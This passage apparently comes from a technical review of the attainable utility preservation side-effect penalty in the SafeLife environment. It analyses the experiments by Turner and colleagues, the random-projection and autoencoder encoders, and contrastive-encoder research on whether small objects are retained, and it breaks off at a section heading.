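Turner and colleagues gave each agent five million steps in total on most tasks. For the AUP agent, this total included 100,000 random steps, split evenly between eight levels. The agent's encoder has six hidden layers, narrowing from 512 units to 128, and outputs a single latent variable. The appendix is inconsistent about how many passes through the images the autoencoder was trained for, giving 100 in the text and 50 in the list of settings.

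The experimenters used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small updates, to learn the auxiliary Q-function over the next million steps. PPO normally learns the value of each state, so they changed it to learn a value for each action, which the AUP penalty needs. The resulting Q-function describes the policy that the agent has actually learned for the auxiliary reward. If that policy is far from the best one, the penalty measures changes in the auxiliary reward the agent would get by following it, which may differ from changes in the most it could get.

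For the last 3.9 million steps, a new PPO agent trained on the task with the penalty and a discount factor of 0.97. The penalty applies only in this stage, so nothing limits the damage done in the first 1.1 million steps. The new agent can also make harmful mistakes as it learns. The method is therefore suited to training in simulation, where damage does not matter.

The paper compares this agent with three others, as well as a version of AUP that uses a random projection in place of the autoencoder:

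- PPO without a penalty.
- A deep Q-network (DQN) without a penalty. It learns a Q-function for the task and usually takes the action with the highest value.
- PPO with a state-change penalty, which is roughly the number of cells that differ from the start of the level.

For each task, the experimenters generated four sets of eight levels, which they call curricula. They used sets because PPO seemed unable to learn levels one at a time. Three of the curricula had five runs each, with different random seeds, and the fourth had three. This makes 18 runs per task for every agent except DQN, which skipped the fourth curriculum and had 15. Every agent was scored on the levels it had trained on, so the main comparison doesn't measure performance on new levels.

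Two tasks had a different training schedule. All agents trained for an extra million steps on append-still, which has more green cells than append-still-easy. On append-spawn, which has spawners, agents first trained for two million steps on append-still-easy levels, and the AUP agent's encoder and auxiliary Q-function trained on both kinds of level. The experimenters tuned their settings only on append-still-easy and used them on all four tasks, so the other three are a fairer test of how well the settings carry over.

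### Results on the four tasks

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | State-change penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | slightly higher | also few side effects, less reward |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
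| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The simple state-change penalty did better than AUP on side effects in two of the three levels without spawners. In a static level, counting changed cells comes close to measuring damage to the green cells. But the penalty also discourages harmless changes, such as pushing a crate aside and putting it back later, which probably explains why its agent always earned less reward than AUP's. These results favour the simpler penalty if the designer knows the environment is static and can accept a lower reward.

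The state-change penalty failed on levels with spawners, as it had for Wainwright and Eckersley. Random growth brings large penalties soon after a level starts, which outweigh the task reward and discourage the agent from moving on to new levels. In the later experiment, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically. DQN also did very badly on append-spawn, but on append-still-easy it learned slowly and eventually earned more than AUP.

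AUP's result on append-spawn is the most impressive of the four. Reconstruction should work worst in these levels, because the yellow growth varies constantly and could take up the only latent. But the agent earned 11% more than PPO with 39% of the side effects, on a task for which nobody had tuned the settings. Part of the improvement may come from its episodes being a third shorter, which left less time for accidents. If damage builds up steadily over an episode, though, the AUP agent still caused about 40% less damage per step.

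On append-still, the AUP agent averaged about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO, and earned less reward. This suggests that it had become hesitant.

The results vary widely around these averages. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, noted that several of the main curves in the paper by Turner and colleagues overlap widely, and that it is unclear what a given percentage would mean in a realistic environment. The reviewers read an earlier draft, which reported 46% of PPO's side effects on append-spawn, not 39%. The published appendix separates the results by curriculum and concludes that AUP's performance depends on which levels the agent gets. Each task had only four curricula, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

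### More latents and more auxiliary rewards

Turner and colleagues then tried every combination of latent size and number of levels on append-still-easy, and changed the number of auxiliary rewards and the final λ one at a time. They ran each setting 15 times, five on each of three curricula, and averaged the scores over the last 100 episodes.

| Setting | Values tried | What happened at higher values |
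|---|---|---|
| Latents | 1, 4, 16, 64 | more side effects in most cases |
| Auxiliary rewards | 1, 2, 4, 8 | poor results above 2 |
| Levels | 8, 16, 32, a new one each episode | more side effects, and less reward with one latent |
| Final λ | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 | more cautious at 0.5, then no movement at all |

For each number of levels, even the worst combination had fewer side effects than PPO. The most encouraging result came from agents that played a new level in every episode. With 16 latents, they had significantly fewer side effects than PPO and earned about as much reward. This is the only evidence in the paper that AUP with an autoencoder works beyond a small, fixed set of levels.

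According to the text on these tests, the default agent (one latent, one auxiliary reward, eight levels and a final λ of 0.1) earned 98% of PPO's reward with "just over half" of the side effects. The main comparison gives 27.8% of the side effects for the same settings on the same task. The two sets of runs used different numbers of curricula and averaged results differently, and the text gives the starting λ for these tests as 0.01 in one place and 0.001 in another. None of this clearly explains the gap, and Turner reprinted both figures in 2022. A cautious reading is that the default agent removed between just under half and nearly three quarters of the side effects on this task.

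It is unclear why more latents did worse. Turner and colleagues show that the auxiliary rewards were harder to learn with more latents, and suggest that the resulting Q-functions were poor. One reviewer objected that this makes the comparison uninformative, because nobody can separate the effect of a larger latent from the effect of Q-function errors. The objection seems right, and a better test would train the larger versions until their auxiliary rewards stopped improving before comparing side effects.

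The number of latents also changes the strength of the penalty. If the latents are independent and each varies by about one unit, a sum of them with random weights between 0 and 1 varies by about 1.2 units for four latents and 4.6 units for 64. At the same λ, an agent with 64 latents may therefore face a penalty several times as strong. A stronger penalty should normally reduce side effects, but these agents had more of them. Errors in the Q-function are therefore a likelier cause of the extra side effects, though a fair comparison would also have to rescale the penalty.

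The poor results with four and eight auxiliary rewards surprised the experimenters, since adding rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. The design may explain this. They varied the number of rewards while using a single latent, which was itself the reward. Unless they trained a separate encoder for each reward, which the paper does not mention, all eight rewards were the same function or positive multiples of it. Extra rewards then could not add coverage, only more estimates of the same Q-function.

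This makes the test weak evidence against using many auxiliary rewards, though it does not explain why the results got worse. Averaging several estimates should, if anything, make the penalty less erratic. A fairer test would use several latents and draw rewards that depend on different ones.

The draft attributed the worse results with more levels to PPO's difficulty in generalizing. A reviewer was not convinced, because PPO without the penalty did not get clearly worse with more levels. The published version suggests instead that one latent may be too few to encode so many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier. The good result with 16 latents and unlimited levels fits this explanation. The best number of latents probably depends on how varied the environment is, and the default of one may suit only a handful of levels.

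If errors in the auxiliary Q-function add a false penalty that averages 0.6 per step before scaling by λ, an agent that keeps acting loses 0.06 points per step at λ = 0.1, which is small next to the three points for a new cell. At λ = 5, it loses 3 points per step, as much as it gains from a new cell, so standing still becomes the better choice.

### Why might one latent be enough?

One auxiliary reward was enough to reduce side effects in SafeLife, although its levels are vastly larger than the gridworld that needed about five. Turner and colleagues again point to the correlation between attainable utilities. If it is strong, destroying a pattern probably lowers the agent's attainable utility for whichever goal the encoder supplies.

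That fits the lost-access route. But most green patterns in SafeLife are not tools, and it isn't obvious which other goals they serve. They may instead affect the latent directly, by changing how bright or crowded the view is overall. If so, the sign of the latent should matter, as it did for the vase, and the penalty should protect patterns better when the latent is higher in crowded views. Sorting the existing runs by the sign of the latent would be an easy way to test this.

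Another proposal is that the penalty acts as a shaping reward, an extra signal that speeds up learning of the task. PPO took two million steps to converge on append-still-easy. The AUP agent matched PPO's reward 1.4 million steps after its penalized training began, then exceeded it. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance somewhat. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of perfect policies but need not be true of learned ones. If shaping is the main reason for the higher reward, the gain may depend on a lucky match between the latent and the task. For example, a crowded view might be a useful goal for an agent that has to create cells. The agent gained reward on two append tasks and not on the prune task, which fits this idea, but it lost reward on the third append task.

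Another explanation may be that the penalty mostly discourages acting in general. A noisy auxiliary Q-function has this effect, and an agent that acts less will disturb fewer green cells. The long episodes and low reward on append-still fit this explanation, but the short episodes and high reward on append-spawn do not. An agent that receives a fixed penalty for every action other than the no-op would have been a useful control, but the experiment doesn't include one. The version with a random projection comes closest, and it clearly reduced side effects only on append-spawn.

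The reviewers raised other questions that are still open. One asked why the paper used a variational autoencoder, and how the amount of random exploration affects the rewards it produces. Random actions may never reach some parts of a level, which would leave the encoder with no images of them. Another reviewer doubted that long random exploration would be practical in realistic environments. A third asked whether the task reward itself could serve as the auxiliary reward, and whether longer training would lead the agent to satisfy its single auxiliary reward while causing more damage elsewhere. This reviewer was among the paper's strongest supporters, but saw it as a proof of concept rather than a thorough comparison of methods.

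### Later work

No replication of the autoencoder experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest work on SafeLife is Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*. In SARL, one agent learns only to avoid side effects, and a second learns the task while its training keeps its action choices close to those of the first. The first agent can be trained once and reused on other tasks. Unlike AUP, SARL needs a measure of side effects during training, so it does not address harms that nobody has thought to measure. Miret and colleagues call SARL and AUP complementary and did not compare them directly. They tested their agents on 100 levels not used in training, which has not been done for AUP with an autoencoder.

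*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the learned Q-functions with arbitrary scores, such as ratings from smaller AI models, so its results are not evidence about which encoder to use.

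## Can a random projection or untrained network do as well?

A random encoder needs no training data, so it cannot collapse during training, and its latents do not change over time. Turner and colleagues tried one in SafeLife alongside the autoencoder. The random encoder led to more side effects than the autoencoder on all four tasks, but on the task with spawners it led to about half as many as PPO without a penalty. The comparison between the two encoders may be unfair because their penalties probably differed in strength.

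### Two kinds of random encoder

A random linear projection multiplies each pixel of an image by its own fixed random weight and adds up the results. For an image with pixel values x₁ to xₙ, the auxiliary reward is

r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Turner and colleagues applied this encoder to the shrunken greyscale screen.

An untrained network also has fixed random weights, but it passes the image through several layers with a nonlinear step between them, such as replacing every negative number with zero. No one appears to have tried an untrained network with AUP in SafeLife, so the results there don't directly show how well one would work.

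With a random projection, removing a cell changes the reward by the same amount whatever surrounds it. The reward can therefore differ between four cells in a square and four cells spread out only because individual positions have different weights. With an untrained network, the reward can also depend on the arrangement itself. This difference may matter less in SafeLife, because isolated cells soon die and the auxiliary Q-function can learn that.

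The two also respond differently to movement. Image networks are usually convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters everywhere, so a pattern gets a similar response wherever it appears in view. A projection has a separate weight for each position in the window, so when the agent takes a step, the whole picture shifts and every pattern moves to new weights.

Neither a random projection nor an untrained network ignores an object because it is small. In the earlier example of a 100-cell wall and a four-cell block, a projection would give the block about a twenty-fifth of the wall's weight. In principle, almost any visible change alters the reward, but only a large enough change will show up in the auxiliary Q-function.

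### The results in SafeLife

The random projection's results differed greatly between the draft Turner and colleagues first circulated, which used three trials per task, and the published version, which used 18 runs per task. The results below are the published ones, as Turner reprinted them in 2022.

| Task | Projection in the draft | Projection in the published version |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | better than PPO, worse than the autoencoder | less reward than the autoencoder, as many side effects as DQN |
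| prune-still-easy | frequent side effects | same reward and side effects as PPO |
| append-still | much less reward than PPO | slightly worse than the autoencoder on both measures |
| append-spawn | failed to learn | same reward as the autoencoder, 48% fewer side effects than PPO |

On prune-still-easy, the projection gave no visible protection. On append-still-easy, it gave little compared with DQN, which has no penalty. The append-still result is harder to interpret. The autoencoder's agent had 63% of PPO's side effects there, so an agent that did only slightly worse would still have reduced them noticeably. However, the published discussion describes the projection's reductions as slight on every task except append-spawn.

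The published text also contradicts itself about append-spawn. It first states that DQN and the projection "both do extremely poorly", but a few sentences later it reports the 48% reduction and a reward equal to the autoencoder's. The good result is more likely to be correct, because it comes with a number and the discussion repeats that the projection worked well on this task. The other sentence may be left over from the draft, in which the projection failed completely. Even so, the result changed from complete failure to the projection's best, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

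One reviewer of the draft by Turner and colleagues took the gap between the two encoders as a sign that the choice of auxiliary rewards matters. That reading is reasonable if the agents differ only in their encoders. The projection's agent also skipped the 100,000 steps of random exploration, which gave it 4 million steps of penalized training instead of 3.9 million, but this small advantage can't explain why it did worse.

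Skipping the encoder's training saved little compute. Turner reports 7.5 GPU-hours per run with the projection, 8 with the autoencoder and 6 for PPO alone. Both AUP agents still had to process the game screen and train the auxiliary Q-function for a million steps.

### What does a random projection reward?

Turner and colleagues drew the projection's weights uniformly between 0 and 1. Such a weight is ½ on average, so it can be written as ½ + u, where u is equally likely to lie anywhere between −½ and ½. The reward then splits into two parts:

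r(x) = ½ · (x₁ + … + xₙ) + (u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ)

The first part is half the total brightness of the image, whatever weights are drawn, so only the second part is random.

To see their sizes, suppose the shrunken screen has 625 pixels, one for each cell in the agent's window, and every pixel has an intensity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are illustrative figures, not the experiment's settings. The variance of a weight is 1/12, so

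expected reward: 625 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 156

standard deviation across draws: √(625 × 0.5² / 12) ≈ 3.6

Different draws therefore give this image almost the same reward, within a few per cent.

The penalty depends on changes, so comparing two images matters more. Suppose a block of four living cells vanishes, and each cell was 0.5 brighter than the ground beneath it. The brightness part falls by ½ × 4 × 0.5 = 1, while the random part typically changes by about 0.29 in either direction. If n cells all change by the same amount in the same direction, the change in the brightness part is larger than the typical change in the random part by a factor of √(3n), which is about 3.5 for the block and 17 for 100 cells. For damage of this kind, the auxiliary goal is mostly to be somewhere bright.

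If living cells look brighter than empty ground, this is quite a good goal for SafeLife. The agent would want to stay near crowded areas and keep them alive, so destroying a pattern would lower the reward it could expect, at least until it could grow a replacement. If living cells look darker, the reward has the wrong sign, as in the vase example, and drawing new positive weights does not help.

More auxiliary rewards would add little for the same reason. If all pixels varied independently and by the same amount, two rewards with weights between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of about 0.75. Real pixels often brighten or darken together, as when a region fills with cells, which raises the correlation further.

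If the weights instead lie between −½ and ½, with an average of zero, only the random part of the reward remains. The expected reward for the grey image is zero, with the same standard deviation of 3.6, and correlations between draws would typically be within 0.04 of zero. Each new reward would add something, and about half would have the helpful sign for any given cell. However, the vanished block would change the reward by only about 0.29, and a single step by the agent could easily change it more. If the step alters 150 pixels by 0.5 each, the typical change is √(150 × 0.5² / 12) ≈ 1.8.

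A zero-mean projection therefore mostly rewards the agent for standing in particular places. It is the closest SafeLife equivalent of the random rewards in the gridworlds, and it shares part of their drawback. Unless the image consists of large uniform areas, neighbouring positions can have quite different rewards, which makes the Q-function harder to learn. Positive weights make the goal smoother but less varied. A useful control would set every weight to ½, so that the reward measures plain brightness. If this protected the green cells as well as the random projection did, the randomness would have contributed nothing.

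### The cost of a large constant

Positive weights also add a large constant to the reward. With a reward of 156 at every step and γ = 0.97, every auxiliary Q-value is around 156/0.03, or 5,200. Losing the four-cell block for good changes the Q-value by about 32, or 0.6%. Errors of 1% in a network's estimates for different actions would be enough to hide the loss.

The constant cancels between two actions if both continue the episode, but not if one ends it. If the auxiliary value drops to zero at the level's exit, the agent receives a penalty of about 5,000λ for leaving. That is 500 points at λ = 0.1 and 5 points at λ = 0.001, while exiting earns one point. The agent would learn to stay for reasons unrelated to side effects.

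Designers can avoid most of this by subtracting each pixel's average value before projecting the image. The rewards then vary around zero, the exact penalty for ordinary actions stays the same, and the agent no longer loses thousands of points of auxiliary value when it leaves the level.

### Was the projection's penalty weaker?

In the written description of the experiment, λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1 for both AUP agents. The published table of settings, which Turner reprinted, lists a separate λ of 0.001 for the projection. If that value stayed fixed, the projection's final penalty multiplier was a hundredth of the autoencoder's. The entry could also be a mistake or give only the starting value. The training code would show which λ values were used.

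The paper's history suggests that the entry is deliberate. In the draft by Turner and colleagues, the table has a single schedule for every agent, rising to 0.1, and the projection failed on append-spawn and did poorly on append-still. The separate entry appears only in the published version, where both results are much better. An obvious explanation is that the penalty had been far too strong for a reward this large, and that Turner and colleagues lowered it.

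The illustrative figures support the same conclusion. With Q-values around 5,200, errors of 1% would add false penalties of about 5 points per step at λ = 0.1, more than the 3 points for a new cell. An agent facing such penalties would do nothing, yet the agent using the projection earned as much as PPO on prune-still-easy. At λ = 0.001, the false penalty would be only about 0.05 points per step.

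But λ = 0.001 may then have been too weak for the static levels. The penalty for losing the four-cell block would be 0.03 points, too little to deter the agent when a new cell earns 3. If so, the projection's failure on prune-still-easy isn't evidence against random projections, because any agent with almost no penalty would be expected to fail there. Levels with spawners involve much larger changes. The penalty for permanently wiping out 100 living cells would be about 0.8 points even at λ = 0.001, enough to influence the agent. This could explain why the projection helped most on append-spawn.

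These estimates depend on the pixel scale. If the program kept intensities between 0 and 255, all the penalties would be 255 times larger, and 0.001 would already be a strong setting. The 0-to-1 scale is more likely, because the continuous Bernoulli autoencoder requires it and the paper describes the same image processing for both encoders. Either way, the experiment did not match the strength of the two penalties, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the encoder. Running the projection at several values of λ, with the average image subtracted, would be an easy way to find out.

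### Evidence from curiosity research

The best-known case for untrained networks comes from a different use of encoders. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents that received no reward from the game at all, only a curiosity reward for being surprised. One network turns the observation x into features φ(x), and a second network f predicts the features of the next observation from the current one and the action. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

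‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The agent therefore seeks out situations that it cannot yet predict, and the choice of features determines what counts as surprising.

Burda and colleagues say that good features should be compact, with few dimensions and little irrelevant detail; sufficient, keeping everything important; and stable, because a reward that keeps changing is hard to learn from. They compared four kinds of features in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. One kind, inverse-dynamics features, comes from a network that learns to predict which action the agent took between two observations.

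| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | no | yes | yes | poor in all environments compared |
| Untrained convolutional network | maybe | maybe | yes | beat random play in 70% of Atari games |
| Variational autoencoder | yes | yes | no | no better than the two other encoders, somewhat unstable |
| Inverse dynamics | yes | maybe | no | beat random play in 75% of Atari games |

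Inverse-dynamics features did better than the untrained network in 55% of the Atari games, which is close to a tie. They also seemed to generalize better to new levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues suggest that random features did well partly because they never change and partly because Atari images are simple enough for an untrained network to keep the important information.

This is indirect evidence for AUP, where the main advantage of random features, their stability, is no longer an advantage. The autoencoder in the curiosity study kept training while the agent learned, so the reward kept shifting. AUP freezes its encoder before it learns the auxiliary Q-function, so a trained encoder is as stable as a random one. Burda and colleagues considered training the encoder beforehand, but warned that images from random play are biased towards the places where the agent starts. The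 same problem affects the autoencoder in SafeLife.

A curious agent can explore well even if its features leave out many objects, as long as enough of the other objects change when it reaches somewhere new. But an impact penalty can fail to penalize damage to any object its features leave out.

The inverse-dynamics features suggest training AUP's encoder to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it, which no one seems to have tried. In SafeLife, such a network could identify a "destroy" action from the living cell that disappears next to the agent. It would have to encode such cells whatever their colour, and it could leave out the random growth from distant spawners. But training would do little to make it encode a pattern several cells away, even if the agent had set off the chain of changes that destroyed it.

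*Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments* (Lehuger and Crosby, 2021) tested a β-VAE that was trained and frozen before the curious agent started learning. A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder that gives extra weight to keeping its encodings close to the prior. The agent had to walk around a barrier to reach food in Animal-AI, a simulated 3D world modelled on animal experiments. The frozen autoencoder needed 22% fewer training steps than the best alternative encoder, and it scored higher than an untrained network and inverse-dynamics features on both familiar and new mazes. It also did better than both on the Atari game Breakout.

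Lehuger and Crosby argue that sufficiency matters more as environments become more complex, and that the earlier autoencoder failed because it was unstable. Their result depends on training images that stay representative as the agent improves, and they acknowledge that Breakout is not ideal for this. SafeLife is probably better suited, because a designer could collect images from thousands of generated levels.

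Random encoders remain a common baseline in tests of what Atari encoders record and in zero-shot reinforcement learning, which prepares an agent for rewards it has not yet seen. For AUP, an untrained network with zero-mean weights would be a better baseline than the projection tested in 2020 because it would not mostly measure brightness. It would also test the autoencoder more fairly, provided both penalties were equally strong.

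## Do contrastive encoders keep the small objects that matter?

A contrastive encoder learns by telling matching pairs of images from mismatched ones. It doesn't have to reconstruct the images, so training doesn't favor large textures over small objects. In tests on 22 Atari games, contrastive encoders recorded the positions of small objects far better than a variational autoencoder did. But once a few easy cues are enough to match the pairs, training does little to make the encoder record anything else. The experiments behind these findings did not use an impact penalty or measure side effects, so they are only indirect evidence for AUP.

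### How contrastive learning works

Each training step starts with one image, the anchor. An image that belongs with the anchor is a positive, and an image that doesn't is a negative. As Echchahed and Castro explain, designers can make a positive by altering the anchor, for example by cropping it, or by taking another frame from about the same time. The encoder turns every image into latents, and a score s measures how well the latents of two images match. The usual training objective is the InfoNCE loss:

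L = −ln [ exp s(x, x⁺) / ( exp s(x, x⁺) + Σᵢ exp s(x, xᵢ⁻) ) ]

Here x is the anchor, x⁺ the positive and xᵢ⁻ the i-th negative. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct partner, x⁺. Many versions also divide each score by a temperature. A low temperature gives more weight to the negatives most like the anchor.

Suppose the true next frame scores 3 and three negatives score 2, 0 and 0. The fraction is 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4 + 1 + 1) = 0.68, and the loss is 0.38. If training lowers the first negative's score from 2 to 0, the fraction rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14. To lower that score, the encoder has to record something that distinguishes the anchor from that similar frame. An encoder that gave every image the same latents would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, so the negatives discourage complete collapse.

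### What the loss rewards

In the earlier example of a 100-cell wall and a four-cell green block, each present in half of the images, an autoencoder gains 25 times as much from encoding the wall, but a contrastive encoder gains the same from either. Suppose the contrastive encoder has to find the right partner among 64 candidates, and neither object changes between paired frames. With no information, its loss is ln 64, or 4.16. Encoding either object alone rules out about half of the negatives, which lowers the loss by about 0.7.

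The gains shrink as the encoder records more facts. Once it has recorded ten independent yes-or-no facts of this kind, hardly any negatives still match the anchor by chance, and an eleventh fact lowers the loss by only about 0.02. Doubling the batch size makes room for only about one more fact, and a SafeLife level can easily contain more than ten such facts.

An encoder trained to pair frames close in time tends to first record cues that stay nearly the same from one frame to the next but differ in most other frames. An on-screen clock is ideal because it identifies the moment within an episode almost perfectly, whereas an object that sits still for the whole episode doesn't identify the moment at all.

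### What encoders retained in Atari games

The most direct measurement of what encoders retain comes from Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They used annotated source code to find where 22 games store their variables, then read off the true values of about 300 of them, such as the position of a ball or whether a brick is still there. They trained each encoder on frames from random play, froze it, and trained a linear probe for each variable to predict its value from the encoder's output. They tested the probes on new frames.

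They compared six encoders, all built on the same convolutional network. The pixel-prediction encoder learns by predicting the pixels of the next frame. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) matches the latents of a frame with those of later frames. Spatiotemporal DeepInfoMax (ST-DIM), which Anand and colleagues introduced, also matches small patches of consecutive frames. The supervised encoder trains on the true values and gives a rough upper limit. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false predictions and missed cases.

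| Encoder | Small objects | Agent | Other objects | Score, clock, lives | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value (no encoder) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Untrained network | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Pixel prediction | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| CPC | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
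| ST-DIM | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Supervised | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The first three columns are positions on the screen. Small objects, such as balls and missiles, were the hardest category for every encoder. The autoencoder did no better on them than the untrained network, even though it had 256 latents, compared with one in the main SafeLife experiment. This suggests that an untrained convolutional network would have been competitive with the autoencoder in SafeLife.

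The patches account for much of ST-DIM's advantage. A version that compared only whole frames scored 0.37 on small objects. In the game Boxing, CPC scored 0.79 on the clock but at most 0.19 on the positions of the two boxers. ST-DIM scored 0.92 on the clock and between 0.37 and 0.56 on the positions. It probably did better on the positions because a clock in one corner doesn't help to match a patch somewhere else. Pixel prediction did about as well as ST-DIM on the boxers, which are large, but scored only 0.27 on the clock.

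The closest Atari equivalents of SafeLife's green patterns are the bricks in Breakout and the pins in Bowling, which stay put until something knocks them out. ST-DIM averaged 0.88 in Breakout and 0.96 in Bowling, while the autoencoder averaged 0.57 and 0.50. These averages include other variables, such as the ball and the score. Anand and colleagues also left out variables that hardly changed in their data. A green pattern that random exploration rarely damages would be left out for the same reason, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an encoder would record it.

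A preliminary test in the same study suggests that an agent that has already learned the task is a poor source for the encoder. Networks that PPO had trained to play the games averaged 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames.

Later work raised the overall scores but also found unstable training. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023), in *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas*, enlarged ST-DIM's output from 256 to 16,384 numbers. The average score over 19 games fell from 0.72 to 0.70, but the score on the game Freeway fell from 0.81 to 0.30. The standard deviation on Freeway was 0.36 over five runs, so some runs probably failed while others worked. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning*, reached 0.95 on Freeway and 0.78 on average with a later method. They don't report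 small objects separately.

Contrastive encoders can also lose small objects when the test images differ from the training images. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023), ST-DIM's small-object score fell from 0.53 on complete images to 0.21 when noise hid 40% of each test image. Hiding part of the training images as well raised it to 0.47.

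Small objects remain difficult for newer models of other kinds. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two networks that had learned to simulate Breakout. Linear probes recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but explained only 81–85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and 57–58% in its vertical position.

### When easier cues crowd out the rest

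Feature suppression happens when an encoder fails to record a feature because other features already solve the training task. Chen, Luo and Li measured it in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020), using images of two handwritten digits. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained a contrastive encoder on cropped versions of these images and used a linear probe to identify the small digit.

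| Width of the other digit | Accuracy on the small digit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% |
| 50 | 87.5% |
| 60 | 24.9% |
| 80 | 20.3% |
| 80, untrained network | 16.5% |
| 80, supervised network | 99.0% |

The loss doesn't favour large objects, so the large digit probably dominated the representation because the network learned it first. Its exact shape may then have been enough to match most pairs. A lower temperature raised the last contrastive result only to 39.9%. But an encoder trained on images of eight digits of equal size identified a single digit with about 99% accuracy. Many small patterns may therefore be less of a problem for SafeLife than one dominant cue.

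In another test, Chen and colleagues added a few random bits to each image and kept them the same in both versions of it. This stopped the contrastive encoder from learning the digits but barely affected a variational autoencoder. Anand and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, since their weaknesses differ. Robinson, Sun and colleagues are less optimistic in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), because an earlier combination had protected some features at the expense of others.

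Robinson and colleagues also prove two results about encoders that minimize the InfoNCE loss, assuming unlimited negatives and independent, evenly distributed features. First, for any feature, some of these encoders record it and others discard it completely, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the encoder has kept a particular object. Second, if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimizes the loss discards it.

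The second result suggests that choosing negatives that share the unwanted cues can control what the encoder records. But this can also make the encoder omit something else. When Robinson and colleagues made the matching task harder on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, the encoder represented shape and texture better but colour worse. They reduced this feature suppression, without extra computation, by training on both the original latents and latents altered to weaken the features the encoder already relies on.

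Researchers are still working on feature suppression. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which applies contrastive learning to leukaemia diagnosis, defines suppression relative to a chosen list of target features. This works for a known diagnosis, but AUP is meant for cases where nobody can list everything that matters.

### Choosing negatives for SafeLife

*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) shows that the choice of negatives can determine what an encoder records. Gulati and Nemenman trained encoders on short videos of a randomly moving dot, adding a noise pattern that stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos. With negatives from other videos, the encoder recorded the noise, and as the noise grew stronger, a probe for the dot's position did little better than guessing. When the negatives came from the same video,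 the noise was useless for matching, and the probe did about as well as a supervised network. They found the same in recordings of a real pendulum.

The fixed pattern that Gulati and Nemenman treat as a nuisance may, in SafeLife, be the green block that the penalty should protect. Negatives from other levels would make an intact block useful to the encoder, because the block helps to identify the level. But the walls identify the level just as well, and they never change. With only eight levels, as in the main experiment by Turner and colleagues, three yes-or-no facts about the walls could be enough to tell them apart. The encoder might then record the level and give the same latents whether the block is alive or dead.

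When negatives come from the same episode, the encoder can't use the walls to tell frames apart, at least while the view stays in one place. It also can't use any green pattern that survives the whole episode. It can still use a pattern that the agent destroys halfway through, because that pattern distinguishes the frames before the damage from those after it. Gulati and Nemenman's results support this indirectly. With negatives from the same video, noise interfered most when it changed over roughly the length of the video, which suggests that the encoder was encoding the noise.

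Spawners complicate both choices. The yellow growth around them changes constantly, but it changes little between consecutive frames, so it is an excellent cue for matching them. If the paired frames are 50 steps apart, the growth will usually have changed too much to help, but a stationary green pattern will look the same unless something has disturbed it.

This suggests a design that seems worth testing. The positive would come from the same episode, perhaps 50 steps later, and the negatives from other runs of the same level. The agent would stand on the same cell in all these frames, because its view moves with it.

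| Cue | Negatives from other levels, next-frame pairs | Negatives from the same episode, next-frame pairs | Negatives from other runs of the level, pairs 50 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | useful | useful only as the view moves | useless |
| Agent's position | useful | useful | useless |
| Green pattern, never damaged | useful but redundant | useful only as the view moves | useless |
| Green pattern, damaged in some runs | useful but redundant | useful if damaged partway through | useful |
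| Yellow growth | useful | useful | mostly useless |

The last column comes closest to what an impact penalty needs, but it depends on the data. If random exploration never reaches a pattern, the pattern looks the same in every run, and training doesn't reward the encoder for recording it. The original procedure allows 12,500 random steps per level, which would probably damage patterns near the start but might miss those farther away. A designer could start some runs elsewhere in the level, or delete patterns at random in the simulator, without having to judge which patterns matter.

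### From a readable fact to an auxiliary reward

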